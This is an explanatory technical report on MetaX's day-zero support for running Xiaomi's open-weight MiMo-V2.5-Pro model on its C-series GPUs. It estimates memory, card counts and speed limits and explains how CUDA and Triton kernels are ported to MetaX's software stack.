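# MetaX's release-day support for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro on Chinese GPUs

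## What MetaX announced on 28 April 2026

On 28 April 2026 Xiaomi, the Beijing maker of phones and electric cars, published the finished version of its large language model MiMo-V2.5-Pro for anyone to download. The same day MetaX, a Shanghai AI chip designer, announced that the model ran on its Xiyun C-series chips. Most AI developers write their software for chips from the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. Chinese companies therefore have a strong interest in showing that large models run on domestic chips, meaning chips designed by Chinese companies, wherever they are made.

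Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that MetaX had completed a "Day Zero ultra-fast adaptation" of the model, so that it could "run smoothly" on the C-series platform. The newspaper directly quoted only one sentence from MetaX, which gave no technical details and called the adaptation "a significant step forward" for Chinese chips and Chinese models together.

Xiaomi's release note was slightly more technical. It credited the C series with native support "from Triton syntax to Muxi GPU instruction set" and with "better performance". Muxi is MetaX's Chinese name, and Triton is a language for writing the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Xiaomi was claiming that MetaX's software, MXMACA, can translate such programs into instructions that MetaX's chips execute. Xiaomi did not say whether the performance was better than that of another company's chip,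 an earlier version of MetaX's software, or something else, so nobody can check the claim. It left the sentence unchanged when it updated the note on 28 May.

Neither text specifies the exact chip, the number of chips, the number format, the speed, or the length of text the model could handle on MetaX's hardware. MetaX may have told its customers more than Global Times quoted.

### The two companies

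Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian, all formerly of the American chipmaker AMD, founded MetaX in September 2020. The company sells three lines of graphics processing units (GPUs): the N series for running finished AI models, the C series for training models and general computing, and the G series for drawing graphics. MetaX listed its shares in Shanghai on 17 December 2025, and they rose 693% on the first day. Its April 2026 statement therefore reached investors as well as customers. The company filed for a second listing in Hong Kong in July 2026.

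Xiaomi's models come from an in-house team led by Luo Fuli, who previously worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Luo said the team had 100 people in a podcast interview summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The team launched a smaller model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025 and MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026. The later model was roughly three times as large, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice*. The team built MiMo-V2.5-Pro to carry out long jobs by itself. In one demonstration, Xiaomi had it write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for a Peking University course project. The model finished in 4.3 hours, after 672 calls to outside tools, and passed all 233 hidden tests.

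### What it means to run the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Most of the computation consists of multiplying numbers that represent the text by numbers stored in the model, called parameters. The values of the parameters after training are the model's weights. Xiaomi says MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, and its MIT license also allows commercial use and further training without asking for permission.

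MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. According to *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model, 69 of the 70 layers have this design, each with 384 experts, and each token uses eight of them per layer. Including the parts of the network that process every token, the model uses 42 billion parameters per token, about 4% of the total. The arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a model with 42 billion parameters, but the hardware must still hold all 1.02 trillion because the next token may need different experts.

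Training is the computation that produces the weights. A program repeatedly has the model predict the next token in a large body of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers without changing the weights. Developers train models of this size on large clusters of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas vLLM's guide specifies only eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to run this one.

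MetaX's announcement concerns inference. *딥시크가 키운 천재 소녀가 딥시크를 이겼다*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, also placed all the release-day ports of the model at the inference stage and described Nvidia as still dominant in training. Neither MetaX, in its statement as reported by Global Times, nor Xiaomi, in its line on MetaX, claimed that MetaX's chips trained the model, although one analyst in the Global Times article drew a conclusion about training from such adaptations.

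Inference needs compatible hardware and software. A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the multiplications in a language model. A serving program loads the model's weights, divides them among several GPUs, groups users' requests into batches and sends back the answers. Developers most often use vLLM or SGLang, which are both open source. Both rely on kernels, small programs that each perform a single operation, and a kernel written for an Nvidia GPU does not automatically run on a MetaX one.

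Xiaomi published the weights in FP8, a number format that takes one byte per value. In the variant Xiaomi used, one bit stores the sign, four bits store the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and three bits store its digits. Each block of weights also shares a scaling factor. A chip without circuits for FP8 arithmetic can still run the model, but its software has to convert the values to another format. Storing them in BF16, which takes two bytes per value, doubles the memory the weights need. INT8, which stores whole numbers in one byte, avoids that increase but rounds the values differently, which can change the model's answers.

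### What the missing details would settle

The "C series" is a family of chips that includes the C500, which MetaX first tested in June 2023, and later chips such as the C550. A customer who owns one of these chips cannot tell from the April statement whether the model runs on it. FlagOS, an open-source project that adapts models to chips from different makers, later gave more detail for other models. It named the C550 in describing its port of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and for Hy3 it published a launch command that splits the model 16 ways across two machines with MetaX chips.

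The number of chips determines the cost of a working system, and the weights of MiMo-V2.5-Pro alone occupy about a terabyte. The context length, meaning the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, also affects how much memory is needed, because the serving program stores data for every earlier token. Xiaomi designed the model for up to a million tokens, but an operator who is short of memory can set a much lower limit. The model would still "run" with that limit, or if it produced only one token per second, which is far too slow for the long coding jobs Xiaomi had in mind. The April wording could describe either a fast system that handles the full million tokens or a slow one that handles a few thousand.

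AMD, which also supported the model on release day, disclosed considerably more. In its technical guide, AMD (2026) named the chip (the MI355X) and the number of GPUs (eight), and supplied ready-made software packages and the exact commands for starting the model under two serving programs. It also included a command for testing the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, so anyone with the hardware could check that the port gave correct answers. AMD published no score from that test and no speed figures, describing performance only as "high-throughput, low-latency". MetaX was therefore not alone in omitting performance figures from its release-day announcement, but AMD gave outsiders the means to produce them.

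In August 2026, MetaX announced day-zero support for MiniMax H3, a model that generates several kinds of media, and again named only the "C series", according to *沐曦曦云C系列GPU实现Day 0适配MiniMax H3多模态生成模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. MetaX's vagueness about the GPUs therefore does not point to trouble with MiMo-V2.5-Pro in particular. The company also said its software supported more than 500 AI models, but that count gives little indication of how well any one of them runs.

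### Seven chip vendors on one day

Xiaomi's release note listed MetaX among seven chip vendors, five of them Chinese and two American. The English version of the note does not use the usual English names for some of the Chinese companies. It uses "Muxi" for MetaX and "Suiyuan" for Enflame, which are their Chinese names in Latin letters, and "Days Intelligence Chip" for Iluvatar CoreX, which is a word-for-word translation of its Chinese name, Tianshu Zhixin. The Standard gave the usual English names in the same order, and 鉅亨網 (2026), a Taiwanese financial news site, printed MetaX's Chinese name next to its Shanghai stock code, 688802.

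| Vendor | Name in Xiaomi's English note | Country | Exact chip in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Ali T-HEAD | China | Zhenwu 810E |
| Amazon Web Services | Amazon Web Services | United States | Trainium2 |
| AMD | AMD | United States | None |
| Kunlun (Baidu) | Baidu Kunlun Chip | China | None |
| Enflame | Suiyuan Technology | China | L600 |
| MetaX | Muxi | China | None ("Xiyun C Series") |
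| Iluvatar CoreX | Days Intelligence Chip | China | None |

Xiaomi called the list partial. Huawei is not on it, although Global Times reported that Huawei had announced support for DeepSeek's V4 models on its Ascend chips four days earlier. Enflame, like MetaX, made its own announcement on 28 April, which Global Times described with the same phrase, "Day Zero ultra-fast adaptation".

The vendors probably supplied their own entries in Xiaomi's note. The Amazon entry advertises the company's next chip, Trainium3, which Xiaomi had no obvious reason to promote. If so, the line about "better performance" is MetaX's description of its own product and adds little independent support to MetaX's statement. But Xiaomi itself wrote that the model had "completed the integration and adaptation" with the listed manufacturers, so the port MetaX announced probably exists.

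### What "day zero" measures

"Day-zero" support means that a chipmaker announces support for a model on the day the model is publicly released. Engineers may have started the work weeks or months earlier.

Xiaomi opened a public beta of the model on 23 April, according to both Xiaomi and AMD. Beta users could send requests to Xiaomi's servers but could not download the weights, which Xiaomi described as "about to be" released. Xiaomi made the weights available on 28 April. A chipmaker with no special access would have had only the rest of that day to download about a terabyte of data, adapt its software, test the result and write an announcement.

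At least some vendors had help from Xiaomi. Xiaomi wrote in its release note that it was working with chip manufacturers and the makers of serving programs to provide adaptation code. AMD had its software packages ready on release day and listed the Xiaomi MiMo team among the contributors. This suggests that vendors had the code, and probably the weights, before 28 April. The evidence for MetaX is only indirect, since neither company disclosed when MetaX's engineers began work or what they had received.

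The model's design would also have shortened the work. In *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, its description of the model on the download site Hugging Face, Xiaomi traced two of the less common parts to MiMo-V2-Flash, its December 2025 model. One is the way the model combines two kinds of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The other is a component that proposes several tokens at a time. A chipmaker that had already adapted its software to MiMo-V2-Flash could have reused much of that work.

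Day-zero support may also come in a provisional version of the software. Xiaomi announced day-zero support for vLLM, but vLLM's guide said the stable release did not yet support the model and directed users to a special build. MetaX has not disclosed whether its customers also needed a special build.

Chipmakers had a commercial reason to support new models on release day. Unnamed industry insiders cited by 鉅亨網 said day-zero chip support had gone from a bonus to a condition for launching a model. A new model can also lose attention quickly. TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) reports that Xiaomi stopped offering MiMo-V2.5-Pro through its own online service on 21 October 2026, less than six months after the release, and moved customers to the newer V2.6 family. Anyone who has the weights can still run the older model on MetaX's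 chips or any others that support it.

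## How much memory the model needs and what MetaX's chips provide

MetaX did not disclose how many chips it used for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but the published specifications of the model and the C-series chips imply a minimum. The model needs at least 16 of the 64 GB cards MetaX was mass-producing in April 2026, normally spread across two servers. If press reports about the newer C600's memory are right, the model could fit in a single eight-card C600 server, as it does with Nvidia's H200.

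### The weights

The 1.02 trillion parameters fill 1.02 terabytes (TB) in FP8 and 2.04 TB in BF16.

The experts take up nearly all of that space. The model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists the size of every layer. If each expert has the usual three matrices, each 6,144 by 2,048, it holds 37.7 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 69 layers, that comes to 1.00 trillion parameters, about 98% of the model.

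The published weights are slightly larger than 1.02 TB because Xiaomi left one matrix in each attention layer in BF16. Those 70 matrices hold about 7 billion parameters and add 7 GB. A few smaller items bring the total to about 1.03 TB.

### The KV cache

The serving program also needs memory for the text it is working on. In each attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well each key matches. The program stores the keys and values in the KV cache because recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation. The cache grows with the length of the text.

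MiMo-V2.5-Pro limits this growth by using two kinds of attention layer. Ten of its 70 layers use full attention, which looks back at every earlier token. The other 60 use sliding-window attention, which looks back only 128 tokens, so the program can discard anything older. For a text of N tokens, the full layers store 10N sets of keys and values and the window layers store at most 60 × 128. A model with 70 full layers would store 70N. The saving is therefore

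70N / (10N + 60 × 128)

This formula is valid only if all layers store the same amount per token, and according to the configuration file, they do. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values. Each layer therefore stores eight sets per token, each with a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128. That is 8 × (192 + 128) = 2,560 numbers per token per layer, or 5,120 bytes in BF16.

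| Tokens in the text | Cache with 10 full and 60 window layers | Cache with 70 full layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 GB | 0.36 GB | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | 0.55 GB | 3.6 GB | 6.5 times |
| 100,000 | 5.2 GB | 36 GB | 6.9 times |
| 1,048,576 (the maximum) | 54 GB | 376 GB | 7.0 times |

The results agree with Xiaomi's engineering article *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), which reports that the cache is roughly a seventh of its full-attention size and that the gains are marginal for short texts. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve the figures in the table.

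The saving also depends on the serving software. When Xiaomi first offered its models online, it built on a version of SGLang that cached the full history for every layer, including the window layers. Xiaomi's engineers got the sevenfold reduction only after splitting the cache into two pools, one for each kind of layer. Xiaomi says the mainstream serving programs have since adopted similar designs. A port to MetaX's chips without a split cache would need up to 376 GB for a single text of maximum length, instead of 54 GB.

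### What MetaX has disclosed about the C series

MetaX described three C-series chips in its June 2025 prospectus for the Shanghai listing: the C500, the C550 and the C600, which was still in development. All three use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The C500 and C550 each have 64 GB of HBM2e, and the C600 has the newer HBM3e. The prospectus does not state the C600's capacity, but the market research firm TrendForce, citing EE Times China, put it at 144 GB.

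MetaX gave no exact memory bandwidth or peak arithmetic rate for any of the three. It wrote only that the C500 series was in the "first tier" of Chinese chips on both measures, and that leading Chinese chips reached about 0.5 to 2 TB per second of bandwidth and 100 to 300 trillion BF16 operations per second (TFLOPS). EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500*, a page in an unofficial chip database, lists more precise C500 figures, labeled as vendor claims. The bandwidth figure, 1.8 TB per second, fits MetaX's description, but the BF16 rate, 128 TFLOPS, is near the bottom of MetaX's range. That is hard to reconcile with "first tier", so the true rate may well be higher.

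| | C500 | C550 | C600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 64 GB HBM2e | 64 GB HBM2e | HBM3e, 144 GB according to TrendForce |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s according to EvoKernel | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Peak BF16 rate | 128 TFLOPS according to EvoKernel | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Peak INT8 rate | 256 trillion operations/s according to EvoKernel | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Native FP8 | No | Probably not | Yes, peak rate undisclosed |
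| Process node | 7 nm according to EvoKernel | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Links to other cards | 7 MetaXLink ports | 7 MetaXLink ports | 7 MetaXLink ports |
| Volume production | February 2024 | Undisclosed | May 2026 |

MetaX's product tables have no separate entry for the C588, another chip in the series. In October 2025, the Chinese news site 环球网 described the next flagship, the C700, as a planned chip with large gains in computing, memory and communication, but gave no figures.

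The prospectus is not entirely consistent about which chips support FP8. In one passage, MetaX lists FP8 among the formats its training and inference GPUs support, without distinguishing between chips. But elsewhere it says the C600's new architecture "added" FP8 instructions for matrix arithmetic. The C500 and C550 share the previous architecture, so they probably lack those instructions. EvoKernel also lists FP8 as unsupported on the C500. On these chips, the software can convert all the weights in advance, or keep them in FP8 and convert each block just before using it.

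MetaX began volume production of the C600 in May 2026, after the announcement about MiMo-V2.5-Pro, according to its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). Red Hot Cyber's *Made in China! Muxi presents the Xiyun C600 general-purpose GPU* (2025) had reported in October 2025 that the chip was still in functional testing and that volume production would begin by the end of that year. MetaX's engineers may have tested the model on early C600s, but a customer who already owned a large number of C-series cards on 28 April 2026 almost certainly had the 64 GB kind.

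### How many cards the model needs

Memory makers count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than the decimal gigabyte used above for the model, so a 64 GB card holds 68.7 decimal gigabytes. The difference matters here because the weights take up 1,030 GB. Sixteen such cards hold 1,100 GB, but they would hold only 1,024 GB if each held 64 decimal gigabytes.

The weights and cache can't use all of the memory either. The launch commands in vLLM's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro* let the serving program use 95% of each GPU's memory. The table applies the same share to every chip and gives the smallest number of cards that can hold the weights. The last column is in decimal gigabytes and is an upper limit, since the program's intermediate results also have to fit in that space.

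| Chip | Format of the weights | Minimum number of cards | Left for the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| C500 or C550 | INT8, or FP8 converted during use | 16 | 15 GB |
| C500 or C550 | BF16 | 32 | 49 GB |
| C600, if it has 144 GB | FP8 | 8 | 145 GB |
| C600, if it has 144 GB | BF16 | 14 | 16 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | FP8 | 8 | 120 GB |

The H200 figures use the 141 GB of memory per chip listed in *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the American research firm SemiAnalysis. By these figures, seven H200s would have too little memory, which is why vLLM's guide specifies eight. With eight, about 120 GB remains, enough for two texts of a million tokens or many shorter ones.

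Sixteen C500s leave much less room. The remaining 15 GB could hold fewer than 300,000 tokens, shared among all users. The capacity could be half that if the software splits every layer 16 ways, because each layer has only eight sets of keys and values and each set would have to be stored twice. An operator could avoid the duplication by giving half the layers to each server. Either way, this setup could not process the million-token texts for which Xiaomi designed the model unless the operator added cards or moved part of the cache to slower memory outside the GPUs.

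Xiaomi's own example runs the model under SGLang on 16 GPUs of an unnamed type, handles up to 128 requests at once and reserves only 70% of the memory for the weights and cache. With that 70% setting, the weights alone would need at least 22 of MetaX's 64 GB cards, which would take three servers at the usual eight cards each.

So if MetaX ran the model on C500s or C550s, it probably used at least two servers. That would be consistent with FlagOS's later launch command for Hy3, which used two machines.

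These counts are for inference. Training takes far more memory because, for every parameter, the program must also store the latest correction and running averages of past ones. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter. For this model that would be 16 TB, enough to fill nearly 240 of the 64 GB cards, not counting intermediate results.

### How memory bandwidth limits writing speed

To generate one token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory. They do little arithmetic with each number they read, so the speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Xiaomi's engineers describe the time per token as proportional to the bytes read for the parameters and the cache.

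The 42 billion active parameters would take 42 GB at one byte each. They include the 7 billion attention parameters that Xiaomi left in BF16, however, so the actual figure is about 49 GB. In BF16 throughout, it is 84 GB. Dividing the combined bandwidth of all the cards by this amount gives the highest possible speed for a single user with a short text:

- Sixteen C500s, at EvoKernel's 1.8 TB per second each, read 28.8 TB per second, which allows about 590 tokens per second with one-byte weights.
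- Thirty-two C500s with BF16 weights have twice the bandwidth but more to read, and reach about 690.
- Eight H200s, at the 4.8 TB per second each that SemiAnalysis lists, reach about 780.

For eight C600s, the limit is about 160 tokens per second for every TB per second of bandwidth per card. MetaX has not disclosed the C600's bandwidth.

No real system reaches these limits, because cards also spend time communicating with each other and don't always read memory at full speed. The limits are useful mainly for comparison. On bandwidth alone, 16 C500s would be about three-quarters as fast as eight H200s, so an operator could make up most of the per-chip difference by using twice as many chips.

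Long texts lower the limit because the chips also have to read the cache for every new token. At a million tokens, they read 54 GB of cache as well as 49 GB of weights, so the limit for eight H200s falls from 780 tokens per second to about 370. If all 70 layers used full attention, the chips would have to read 425 GB per token, and the limit would be about 90 tokens per second even if the cache fitted in memory.

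The component that proposes several tokens at a time raises the limit on output speed, because the main model can check all the proposals while reading its weights only once. Xiaomi says this triples the speed. The gain depends on how often the proposals are right and on whether a port to another chip supports the feature.

When 64 users each need a token at the same time, the chips can read the attention weights once for all of them, but the users' tokens will mostly go to different experts. If the tokens were spread evenly and independently across the experts, they would use about 74% of the experts in each layer, and the chips would read some 770 GB per step instead of 49 GB. That would limit 16 C500s to 37 tokens per second for each user, or about 2,400 in total, and eight H200s to 50 per user, or 3,200 in total. Serving more users at once therefore increases total output considerably,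 but each user's answer arrives much more slowly.

The speed of reading a long prompt depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, because the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 840 trillion operations, not counting attention. Sixteen C500s would need 0.4 seconds at EvoKernel's BF16 rate, or 0.18 seconds at the top of the range in MetaX's prospectus. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives a peak FP8 rate of 1,979 TFLOPS for Nvidia's H100, and the H200 uses the same processor with more memory. At that rate, eight H200s would need only 0.05 seconds. The C500 is much further behind in processing prompts than in writing answers. This matters for the long coding jobs Xiaomi had in mind, in which the model reads large amounts of code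 and output from other programs.

### Why the links between cards matter

No single card can hold the model, so the cards have to exchange data for every token. The amount depends on how the operator divides the model among them.

The setup in vLLM's guide splits every layer across eight GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and the GPUs add their parts together, normally twice per layer, or 140 times per token. Each exchange involves only about 12 kilobytes for a single user, so its startup delay matters more than the link's bandwidth. On 16 C500s, reading the weights for one token takes at least 1.7 milliseconds. If every exchange took 10 microseconds, communication would add 1.4 milliseconds and nearly halve the speed.

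Xiaomi's SGLang example instead spreads whole experts over the 16 GPUs, with 24 experts from each layer on every GPU. A token's eight experts may be on eight different GPUs. In each of the 69 expert layers, the software sends the token's 6,144 numbers to those GPUs and collects the results. Over all the layers, this transfers up to 13.6 megabytes per token in BF16.

That is little for one token, but a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces up to 136 GB of traffic. If the 16 cards are in two servers, each card sends about 8.5 GB, half of it to the other server. EvoKernel lists a network connection of 100 gigabits per second for each C500, so the traffic between servers would take about a third of a second, roughly as long as the arithmetic for the whole prompt. The other half would take about 0.02 seconds over MetaX's own links within a server, which EvoKernel lists at 200 GB per second. Software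 can hide some of the delay by sending data for one group of tokens while computing another.

This is the main disadvantage of needing 16 cards instead of eight. Eight H200s can exchange all their data inside one server over Nvidia's NVLink. SemiAnalysis puts the H200's generation of NVLink at 450 GB per second per GPU.

MetaX connects its cards with MetaXLink, its counterpart to NVLink. According to the prospectus, MetaXLink matches the H200's link bandwidth and can directly connect up to 64 cards. The half-year report puts the limit at 128. A customer with such a system could keep all traffic between 16 cards on MetaXLink instead of the slower network. However, EvoKernel describes a C500 system in which MetaXLink connects only eight cards. MetaX has not disclosed which kind of system ran MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

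If many tokens go to experts on the same card, the other cards have to wait for that card before the next layer can begin, even if the links between them are fast. Xiaomi's engineers name balancing work among cards as one of the main difficulties in serving mixture-of-experts models.

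## How software written for Nvidia GPUs is made to run on MetaX's

Most of the kernels in vLLM and SGLang use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which combines an extended version of C++ with a compiler, libraries of ready-made kernels and a driver. MetaX built MXMACA to resemble CUDA, so much of this code only needs recompiling. MetaX's engineers have to rewrite or replace the rest, including code for several unusual parts of MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

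MetaX has not described how it ported the model, but its public software and ports of two related models to Baidu's and Huawei's chips give a fairly good idea of what the work involved.

### From a user's request to the chip

| Layer | With an Nvidia GPU | With a MetaX GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | vLLM or SGLang with CUDA kernels | vLLM without CUDA kernels plus a MetaX plugin, or a MetaX build of SGLang |
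| PyTorch | CUDA build | MetaX build |
| Kernels | CUDA kernels and Nvidia's libraries | mcoplib and MetaX's other libraries |
| Compiler | Nvidia's compiler | MetaX's compiler, MXCC |
| Driver | Nvidia's driver | MetaX's driver |
| Chip | Nvidia's instructions | MetaX's instructions |

When a request arrives, vLLM adds it to a batch, reserves space in the KV cache and runs the model's code. Chipmakers can add their own code to vLLM through plugins, separate packages that vLLM loads when it starts. MetaX's plugin for the C series, vLLM-MetaX (2025), replaces only the parts of vLLM that depend on the chip.

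However, the standard vLLM download is unsuitable for MetaX's chips. vLLM-MetaX's *Installation* guide tells users to build vLLM for an "empty" device, which leaves out the CUDA kernels. The guide warns that MetaX's chips can mistakenly pass some of the standard package's checks for Nvidia GPUs. MXMACA's resemblance to CUDA, which otherwise saves work, causes this problem, and vLLM may then choose code that fails on a MetaX chip.

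Model developers write their code with PyTorch, a library that supplies operations such as matrix multiplication and sends each one to a kernel for the chip in use. PyTorch finds the kernel by name. For example, vLLM's code can call an attention operation as `torch.ops._C.paged_attention_v1`. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch uses that name to find a CUDA kernel that comes with vLLM. The sample code in MetaX's *mcOpLib* loads MetaX's kernel library, mcoplib, and calls the operation by the same name, so the model's code does not have to change.

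The library has kernels for vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy, another serving program. After releasing version 0.11.2 of the plugin in January 2026, MetaX moved these kernels out of the plugin so it could update them separately. It left a copy in the plugin's source code for developers but warns that the copy may differ from mcoplib in correctness and speed.

Engineers have to compile kernels before the chip can run them. Build scripts for CUDA software look for Nvidia's compiler in the folder set by `CUDA_PATH`. MetaX's instructions point this setting to a folder belonging to cu-bridge, MetaX's compatibility tool, so the scripts find MetaX's tools instead of Nvidia's. This process now depends less on Nvidia's own software. The instructions for version 0.10.2 of the plugin, in vLLM-MetaX's *vLLM metax*, also included downloading Nvidia's CUDA 11.6 toolkit, a step the newer guide omits.

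The driver reserves memory on the chip, loads the compiled kernels and queues them. MetaX supplies its own driver. In its August 2026 statement, which IT之家 reported, the company said MXMACA covers everything from the driver and compiler to connections with more than 40 AI frameworks.

MetaX's chips cannot run programs already compiled for Nvidia's, so the resemblance to CUDA helps only where engineers have the source code. Nvidia does not publish the source code of some of its most important libraries, so MetaX has to write substitutes.

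### Why recompiling is not enough

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest public account of moving a language model's kernels to MetaX's chips. Two of the researchers work at MetaX, and most of the others at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team trained two models on C550s and adapted vLLM to run them there.

For the kernels written in CUDA, they first redirected CUDA calls to MXMACA, without changing the code that made them. They then measured which operations were slow and rewrote those, including attention over long texts, to use the chip's matrix multiplication circuits. They also rearranged frequently used data to fit the chip's fast on-chip memory, and replaced basic operations with MetaX's own libraries, such as mcFlashInfer2.

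Pan and colleagues write that models can usually run efficiently on MetaX's chips without extensive code changes. That may be true for users, but only because MetaX and its partners have already adapted the underlying software. The first of these steps was meant to get the code running and the others to make it faster, so a company could truthfully announce that a model runs on its chips after completing only a small part of the work.

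An inference port is also smaller than a training port because it can leave out the second set of kernels that training needs to calculate how each weight should change.

Recompiled code can fail as well as run slowly. In May 2026, MetaX's engineers fixed an error in vLLM-MetaX in which a kernel exceeded the available shared memory, a small, fast store that groups of threads use for intermediate results. Programmers often size a kernel's working data for a particular Nvidia chip, and that data may not fit in another chip's shared memory.

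Developers also keep adding new kernels. vLLM's release notes for version 0.20.0 list 546 changes from 257 contributors. One change made FlashAttention 4, a set of attention kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, the default for processing prompts in models with DeepSeek's type of attention. MetaX has to check each release for such changes and supply its own kernels where necessary.

Language models can already do some of this rewriting. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) tested them on translating 45 common CUDA operations into fast MXMACA versions. The paper's own 30-billion-parameter model produced faster code on average than much larger general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. But the test covered only fairly simple operations, such as summing or rescaling lists of numbers, and did not include attention or expert routing, which are the hard parts of porting MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

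### Compiling a Triton kernel

The only technical detail in Xiaomi's line on MetaX was its support for Triton. Programmers write Triton kernels in a form of Python and leave many of the chip-specific decisions to the compiler. This kernel converts FP8 weights to BF16:

```python
@triton.jit
def fp8_to_bf16(w_ptr, scale_ptr, out_ptr, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    b = tl.program_id(0)
    i = b * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
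    w = tl.load(w_ptr + i).to(tl.float32)
    s = tl.load(scale_ptr + b)
    tl.store(out_ptr + i, (w * s).to(tl.bfloat16))
```

The GPU runs many copies of the kernel at once, one for each block of weights. Each copy finds its block number, loads the block's weights and their shared scaling factor, multiplies each weight by the factor and stores the results. For simplicity, the code assumes that each block's weights are next to each other in memory.

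None of these lines mentions a particular chip. Triton's compiler first turns them into a general description of operations on whole blocks, which is largely the same for every chip. It then has to make several decisions that depend on the hardware:

- It divides each block among the chip's threads. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, but some other makers' chips use groups of 64, which requires a different division.
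- It decides how many bytes each thread reads at a time and where to keep them.
- It translates `.to(tl.float32)`. A chip with FP8 support can convert the weights with dedicated instructions. For a chip without it, the compiler has to produce several ordinary instructions that separate the sign, exponent and digits, or else reject the kernel.
- It generates the final code. For Nvidia's GPUs, this is PTX, a low-level language that Nvidia's software turns into machine code. MetaX's version of the compiler generates machine code for MetaX's chips instead.

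The result can be correct but slow, because the programmer still chooses `BLOCK` and the best value may differ between chips. Pan and colleagues searched systematically for values that suited MetaX's chips.

The compiler's decisions also affect how fast a kernel runs. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), a language model translated twelve Triton kernels into PTX for Nvidia's GPUs, and the results ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of code from Triton's compiler. If there is that much room for improvement on the chips Triton supports best, there may well be more on MetaX's. Kernels written directly in CUDA can't go through a Triton compiler, so they need cu-bridge or a replacement in mcoplib.

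### The attention layers

In ordinary attention, the kernel computes a score a_ij for how well token i matches each earlier token j, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_k exp(a_ik)

MiMo's window layers add a learned number s, the attention sink, to the denominator:

w_ij = exp(a_ij) / (exp(s) + Σ_k exp(a_ik))

The weights now add up to less than 1. If the window contains two tokens, each with a score of 0, and s is 2, ordinary attention gives each token a weight of 0.5, but the sink reduces each weight to 0.11. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), each attention head has its own sink, so it can give little weight to all the available tokens when none of them is useful. Xiaomi found that this greatly improved models that combine window and full attention.

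If a chip's attention kernel has no sink term, it may still run without an error, but the attention weights will be too large in all 60 window layers and the model's answers will get worse. A kernel that ignores the 128-token window is also a problem, because it mixes in tokens that those layers never attended to during training.

Xiaomi took the design of the sink from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, so MetaX may already have had a suitable kernel from porting gpt-oss.

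The window can also cause errors in the serving program. When two requests begin with the same text, SGLang can reuse the keys and values it stored for the first one. Xiaomi's engineers found this unsafe in window layers, where the program may already have discarded or overwritten some of that data. They limited reuse to a point in the text where the data for the preceding 128 tokens is still available.

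Another difficulty is that each key has 192 numbers and each value only 128. Many attention kernels assume that the two are the same length. Such a kernel will either stop with an error or read the wrong numbers. Engineers can get around this by adding 64 zeros to each value, but that makes the KV cache 20% larger. MetaX's engineers had met this combination before, and the company's sample code includes an operation for the type of attention in DeepSeek's models, with keys of 192 numbers and values of 128.

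### Baidu's two-day port

Baidu's engineers dealt with both problems when they ported MiMo-V2-Flash, the earlier and smaller model, to Baidu's Kunlun P800 chip. They finished in two days, according to a repost of their account, Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Enabled Two‑Day Adaptation of MiMo Flash V2*. The manual for Baidu's plugin, vLLM-Kunlun, lists a file for the model, which confirms the port but not how long it took.

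At the time, MiMo-V2-Flash was supported only in a development version of vLLM, not in the stable version, 0.13.0. Baidu's engineers changed the part of vLLM that computes keys and values to store the weights for each separately, which solved the problem of unequal lengths. They then wrote a new model class to connect the model to Kunlun's kernels. They also added the sink to an existing window-attention kernel.

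To find errors, they ran the model on both a GPU and a P800 and used a program to compare every layer's outputs. This method catches mistakes that produce no error message, such as a missing sink. They reported no loss of accuracy but gave no test scores. Mcoplib can save its kernels' inputs to disk, which allows similar checks.

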